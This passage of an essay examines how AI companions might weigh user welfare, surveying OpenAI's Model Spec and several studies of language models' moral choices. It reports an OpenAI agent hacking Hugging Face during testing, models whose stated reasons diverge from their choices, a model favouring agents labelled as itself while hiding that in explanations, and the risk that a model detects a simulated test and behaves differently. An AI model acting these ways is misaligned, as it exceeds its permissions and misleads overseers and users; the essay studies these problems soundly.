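The complaint about integrity has little force for a machine with no commitments of its own, since a companion that changes course whenever its calculation changes betrays nothing it cares about. The complaint could matter if engineers one day build machines with lasting projects and some stake in them. For now, it applies more clearly to the people involved, such as an engineer whose employer asks her to build a companion that reports on its users. She is in much the same position as George.

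Williams's objection about responsibility applies even to an agent without an inner life. If a companion is responsible for everything it could prevent, it has no reason to limit itself to preventing Ruth's falls. It may overhear that Maria drinks too much or that Daniel is in debt, and helping them could do just as much good. A human carer interferes less partly because she has her own life and gets tired. Software has no such limits, so its designers have to decide how far its job extends.

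### What the developers publish

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, released on 29 October 2026 with the post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The model is therefore meant to weigh consequences only within those boundaries.

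*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why OpenAI doesn't want a model to work out for itself what is best for the world. OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is "OpenAI's goal, not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". This closely resembles the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure, with the company holding the aim and the model following a method. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality for everyone.

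The method is a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. This order is not morally neutral either. If Daniel paid for the companion and its maker instructed it to report falls, that instruction would rank above Ruth's request for secrecy. She might still have some protection, because the red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include a commitment to safeguard people's privacy. The red lines and the basic hierarchy did not change in October 2026.

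Most of the fixed rules are prohibitions, for example on helping to make biological weapons. A model can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. In the 2025 version, OpenAI instructed models to "default to inaction" if two fixed principles conflict. That is sensible where acting could do irreversible damage and the model knows little about the situation, but inaction can also do irreversible damage, for example when someone is choking.

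OpenAI's March post treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. It says a model should be polite but should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and go against the user's interests. OpenAI also says that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. This leaves open what counts as Edith's interests, and whether a care home could instruct the model to play along when she asks about her husband.

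The October version has more on intervening without being asked. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. In Ruth's case, this supports trying to persuade her and, if she refuses, keeping quiet. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm in an earlier version, from February 2025, so a user on the bathroom floor might call for a different response.

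In one of the new examples, about confidentiality, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai, and the model finds an old order that mentions her severe peanut allergy. OpenAI says the model should ask whether she wants to add a note, and counts it as a mistake either to ignore the allergy or to tell the new restaurant about it without asking her. A consequentialist would agree, because asking takes a few seconds and could save her life. thezvi complains that many of the new examples are easy in this way and give little guidance on hard cases. Ruth's case is harder, because the companion has already asked and she has said no.

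Another example concerns whether a user can bind herself in advance. She tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model should remind her of the earlier instruction, but obey if she explicitly overrides it. thezvi would let people commit themselves more firmly. The same choice would arise if Ruth had once asked the companion to tell Daniel if she ever started hiding falls. Following her latest instruction keeps her from being trapped by a past decision, but it also stops her from protecting herself against a change of heart she could foresee.

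Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's document, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action. A consequentialist can compare the two approaches by their likely results. A model with good character may cope better with situations that no rule anticipated, while a model that follows published rules is easier to predict and easier for outsiders to check. The two approaches differ in degree, since OpenAI also wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

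Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that the update came after an OpenAI agent hacked the company Hugging Face during testing. If a companion obeys its secrecy rule in 95% of conversations, it may reveal the secrets of 500 of the 10,000 people who confide in it, and none of them can tell whether they are among the 500.

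## How language models decide welfare dilemmas

Researchers study how language models choose mostly by giving them short written dilemmas and recording their answers. The answers don't fit utilitarianism or competing moral theories very well, and they often change with the format of the question.

### Impartial help and harm for the greater good

Psychologists measure how utilitarian people are with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that a person rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence, the view that one should do as much good as possible for everyone, including strangers, even when this requires personal sacrifice. One of these is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other four are about instrumental harm, a willingness to harm some people for a greater good, for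 example by accepting the deaths of innocent people if more are saved overall.

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on these statements. Because models are sensitive to the wording and order of the answer options, the researchers phrased the instructions in six ways, some with the scale reversed. They ran each version ten times, for 540 answers per model, and compared the averages with those of 282 members of the public.

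| Who answered | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches no standard moral theory. Utilitarians accept both, since they care only about total welfare. Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, reject instrumental harm but usually don't require impartial beneficence, since they allow people to keep most of their money and put their own families first.

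It is unusual but coherent to believe both that people must give away everything they can spare and that they must never kill one person to save others. This position is also easy for a model to hold, because a model has no savings to give away or family to neglect.

The conclusion fits the smaller models better than the leading ones. Of the 14 models that answered consistently about impartial beneficence, 11 scored higher than the public. GPT-4 scored about the same, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower. These three all scored below 4, which means that on average they disagreed with impartial beneficence. Models rejected instrumental harm more consistently. Of the 11 that gave consistent answers about it, 10 scored below the public.

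With only nine statements, one odd phrase could affect the results. Marraffini and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 draft new statements, kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them, and tested nine of the models on them. The results were similar. However, all 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. If larger models continued to score lower on impartial beneficence, today's models may score lower on it than most of the 15 did, but that is only an extrapolation.

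### Reasons before and after a choice

A model's rating does not show the reasoning behind it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected the reasons models gave in 640 versions of the Moral Machine's dilemma, in which a driverless car can save only one of two groups. Each group has one to five people, who differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. In some prompts, the researchers asked the model to reason step by step before choosing, and in others to choose first and then explain. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. The researchers had labelled eight of these consequentialist and the other eight deontological.

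| | Choice first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of consequentialist over deontological reasons | 23 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Preference for the larger group (0 = never saved, 1 = always saved) | 0.64 | 0.79 |

When models reasoned before choosing, they gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved more people. Samway and colleagues describe this reasoning as mainly deontological, but on these averages it was almost evenly split, with slightly more consequentialist reasons than deontological ones.

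The labels given to the models' reasons explain part of the puzzle. Samway and colleagues label egalitarianism, the idea that all lives have equal value, as deontological. Utilitarians believe this too, and models that cited it more often also tended to save the larger group. Saving the vulnerable is also labelled deontological, although a prioritarian might do it for the sake of the outcome. Rewarding people for past contributions is labelled consequentialist, although the car's choice cannot affect those contributions. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory. The number of people a model saves is therefore better evidence of how much weight it gives to outcomes than the labels on its reasons are.

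They suggest that a model that must choose immediately relies on associations from its training, such as those between social status and worth, and then constructs a justification. In support of this, reasons given before a choice predicted it better than reasons given afterward. They also compared six models trained to reason at length with the most similar ordinary models. The reasoning model saved the larger group more often in all six pairs, and in one pair the score rose from 0.58 to 0.87. Training on people's preferences between replies also raised the score in the four models they checked. Most of the models in this work, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1, now have successors.

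Newer models changed their verdicts less when they reasoned. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, each three times with extended reasoning off and three times with it on. The models also had to name the ethical theory behind each answer.

| Model | Scenarios with a changed verdict | Scenarios with a changed theory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
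| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Madur infers that reasoning changes a model's rationale more often than its verdict, but chance could account for much of the change in both. Even with the setting unchanged, models gave different verdicts across the three attempts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and named different theories on 4 to 22 of them.

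Claude averaged 33 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per answer and Qwen averaged 2,639, so Claude may have been stable only because it hardly reasoned.

Without extended reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, rising to 6.7 with reasoning. That increase is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests Madur ran. He wrote the scenarios himself, and no independent panel checked them. Newer versions of at least four of the five models are already available.

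### Copies that deliberate together

Companies increasingly have several copies of a model work on a task together, and a group can judge a dilemma differently from a single copy. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate how acceptable it is to harm someone for the greater good. Each model answered alone and also after two or three copies of it had discussed the dilemma for six rounds.

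The groups rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, as more acceptable than single copies did, with about 1.8 times the odds of giving a higher rating. When the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch, the ratings did not change significantly. The effect appeared in all six models, though in GPT-4.1 it was significant only for groups of three. The other five were open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of the six have since been superseded.

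Calling this change "more utilitarian" is generous. A utilitarian accepts the harm because five people survive, and would object if the harm outweighed the good. Someone who cares less about rules against harming people might accept it in both cases. Keshmirian and colleagues used further questionnaires to distinguish these attitudes. Earlier research had found that groups of people become more sensitive to consequences, but the groups of models showed either less concern for moral norms or more impartiality between strangers and people they knew. Greater impartiality is a step towards utilitarianism, but less concern for norms is one only if it comes with more concern for welfare.

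Suppose a care company tests one copy of a companion and finds that it refuses to deceive Ruth for her family's benefit. If the company then releases a version in which three copies discuss every hard case, the first test is no longer good evidence of how the companion will behave. Longer discussion may cause part of the shift, since the reasoning models that Samway and colleagues tested also put more weight on numbers. A fair comparison would therefore give a single copy as much time to think as the group.

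### Handing out tasks

In most of these tests, a model gives one verdict at a time. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, instead had 20 models make long series of allocations. Each model managed 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of differing ability. In each of 63 runs, it assigned them 50 mathematical problems and factual questions. When a recipient failed a task, the manager assigned the task again, up to a limit. Shi and colleagues treated each task received as a unit of welfare, comparing it to an opportunity to work.

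They scored each manager by

(1 − Gini) × return on investment

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the manager distributed the tasks. It is 0 if every recipient gets the same number and approaches 1 if one of many recipients gets them all. For example, if three recipients get 10, 1 and 1 tasks, it is 0.5. Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by the total cost of the answers, which depends on their length. A manager with a fairness of 0.6 and a return of 50 scores 30, the same as one with a fairness of 0.3 and a return of 100.

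Shi and colleagues also scored some simple rules. Under the fairness rule, each task goes to whoever has had the fewest so far. Under the efficiency rule, it goes to one of the recipients with the best returns so far.

| Manager | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
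| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

(The scores differ slightly from the products of the two columns, probably because they are averages over many runs.)

Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models, and the fairness and efficiency rules each beat all 20. GPT-5-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were near the top of a popular chatbot ranking, came last and second to last, perhaps partly because highly ranked chatbots relied more on the ratings supplied with the recipients and less on how well the recipients then did. The models may also have been at a disadvantage to the fairness rule, because they saw only the three most recent turns, while the rule uses a full count of everyone's tasks.

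Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a "strong default utilitarian orientation", but their own measure of welfare does not support this. If welfare is the number of tasks received, total welfare is the number of tasks handed out, regardless of who gets them, so a utilitarian would have no reason to favour the strongest recipients. She might even favour weak ones, because a failed task gets handed out again. If extra tasks are worth less to recipients who already have many, she would spread them evenly.

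A high output increases total welfare only if it benefits someone. Correct answers might benefit whoever asked the questions, but the benchmark counts the answers without assigning any welfare to the people who might use them. A hospital manager who gives every operation to the best surgeon, by contrast, may be a good utilitarian if she is thinking of the patients.

The models distributed tasks unequally and gained little efficiency by doing so. Hunyuan-TurboS achieved the highest return of any model, 69.46, which was less than three fifths of the efficiency rule's 122.19. Grok 4's return of 34.93 was barely better than random.

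The models' behaviour was also easy to change. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. In ten models, promising rewards for equal distributions or threatening penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by an average of 0.08. Moral arguments for fairness raised it by only 0.02 or 0.03. Developers have since released successors to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and many of the other models, so the ranking is out of date. Sensitivity to instructions is a more lasting concern, because a company can change how its product treats people by adding one line to a prompt.

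### Knowing what matters and choosing well

A model may give excellent reasons that have little to do with what it chooses. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Language models acting as judges then placed more than 600 answers on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The judges put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where the researchers would expect only about 20% of people's answers. The researchers suspect that training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

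Reasons and choices were broadly consistent in most models, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave reasons based on high principles for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. However, Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, not their choices. Someone can decide whether to steal the drug for a reason belonging to almost any stage. A more convincing test would remove the consideration a model cites and check whether its choice changes. For example, if a model's stated reason for keeping Ruth's secret is that disclosure would upset her, its choice should change when she no longer minds.

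In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) defend language models against the results of an earlier benchmark, MoReBench. Philosophers had listed the points that a good answer to each of its dilemmas should cover, and even the best models missed many of them. Zhu and Lazar thought this unfair because nobody had asked the models for a complete list, so they gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the list.

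| Model | Philosophers' points covered in an open answer | Covered in a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own requirement to be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average, so much of the poor result came from the test.

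But the last row of the table suggests that listing considerations tests knowledge more than judgement. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' points in its list than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a reasonable answer is a different ability from listing them. A companion could list Ruth's privacy, her risk of breaking a hip, Daniel's worry and Maria's time, and still weigh them badly.

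### Training a model on consequentialist principles

Developers could try to make a model weigh these things as a consequentialist would. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They first trained it to be helpful without any safety training, and more than 90% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe.

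They then wrote four constitutions, or short statements of principle. One was consequentialist, one was deontological, one was based on virtue, and one told the model to serve human authority. They collected the unsafe model's replies to harmful requests and had a larger model criticise and rewrite them according to one of the constitutions. For instance, when a user asked whether morning or night was better for shoplifting, the unsafe model offered advice, while the rewritten reply refused and gave a reason. They trained each new version of the small model on 500 rewritten replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

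In some versions, all the rewritten replies concerned harassment, or all concerned illegal acts. Even this narrow training made the models much safer on other topics. It also changed the moral views they expressed when Del Pinal and colleagues asked whether they would agree with 360 statements about ethical beliefs and dispositions. Training on consequentialist replies made models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, even if the replies covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Training on deontological replies had the opposite effect.

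Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and later training selects one of them. A simpler possibility is that the consequentialist replies mentioned harms and benefits more often, and the model learned to approve of sentences that do the same. Asking whether the model agrees with statements cannot distinguish these explanations. One could instead give the model Ruth's case several times with different figures and check whether its choice follows the totals.

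If larger models generalise in the same way, training them on one topic can change their behaviour on another that the developer never considered. A company that trains its AI companion to refuse to write threatening messages because they would cause distress may also make it more likely to reveal a secret when revealing it would do more good than keeping it. But a large commercial model goes through far more training than 1,000 examples, so its behaviour may be harder to change.

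### From written answers to conduct

Written dilemmas are most useful when researchers change one detail that should not matter. A consequentialist and a deontologist may disagree about the right answer, but they can agree that it should not depend on someone's race. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas about a person whose gender and race varied. Some prompts stated these traits, while others made the model work them out by solving a logic puzzle.

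Shafiei and colleagues compared the puzzle and plain-label versions with one that left out gender and race. The puzzle turned models against the person 4.4 percentage points more often than the plain label did, but turned them in her favour only 0.9 points more often. The difference remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles. They suspect that an explicit label makes a question look like a fairness test, and that models have learned to be careful with such questions.

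That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because solving a puzzle may affect a decision in other ways, and people in real conversations reveal who they are through names and stories. GPT-4o and two other models shifted in the opposite direction. A decision against the person is not always worse overall, because other people's welfare may be at stake. But if her race changed the decision, the model has violated the anonymity condition, which total welfare, priority and leximin all meet. A company that tests its companion only with explicit labels may therefore overestimate how fairly the companion treats users.

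Even a well-designed dilemma makes clear that there is a moral choice, lists the options and usually states what will happen. Ruth's companion gets only a remark about a bruise while she is deciding what to have for supper, and perhaps a request not to mention it. It has to notice that the remark matters, connect it with last month's fall, come up with the third option of persuading her, and estimate the effects on two people it hardly knows. A model that reliably chose well when given the options and their outcomes could still fail Ruth because it didn't identify them itself.

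A good result on a written dilemma is weak evidence that a model will act well. A bad result is more useful if the model will face similar choices in practice. For example, a tendency to judge people by their status could affect a model's decisions if it is used to allocate hospital beds. A willingness to push someone in front of a trolley is less directly relevant, because a chatbot is unlikely to face that choice.

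Better evidence would come from giving a model tools and watching what it does. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) did this to study how models treat other models, rather than people. In a task about sharing resources, Claude Opus 4.8 helped another agent 51% of the time when that agent was labeled Opus 4.8 but was really GPT-5.5. With the labels reversed, it helped 15% of the time. When explaining its choices, it usually left out the label and cited efficiency or its own task. If such agents negotiated loans or appointments, this bias would harm the people they represented, and reading the agents' explanations would probably not reveal it.

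Developers could test a companion in the same way. They could give it a simulated user, several weeks of ordinary conversation, records of her falls and a working telephone line to a simulated son. They could vary her risk of breaking a hip, how strongly she wants secrecy and who pays for the service. If the companion rings the son more often when he pays, but no more often when the risk doubles, it is not responding to her welfare, even if it gives welfare-based answers on a questionnaire. The model might still detect the simulation and behave differently in a real home, so developers would also need to keep monitoring its behaviour after release.
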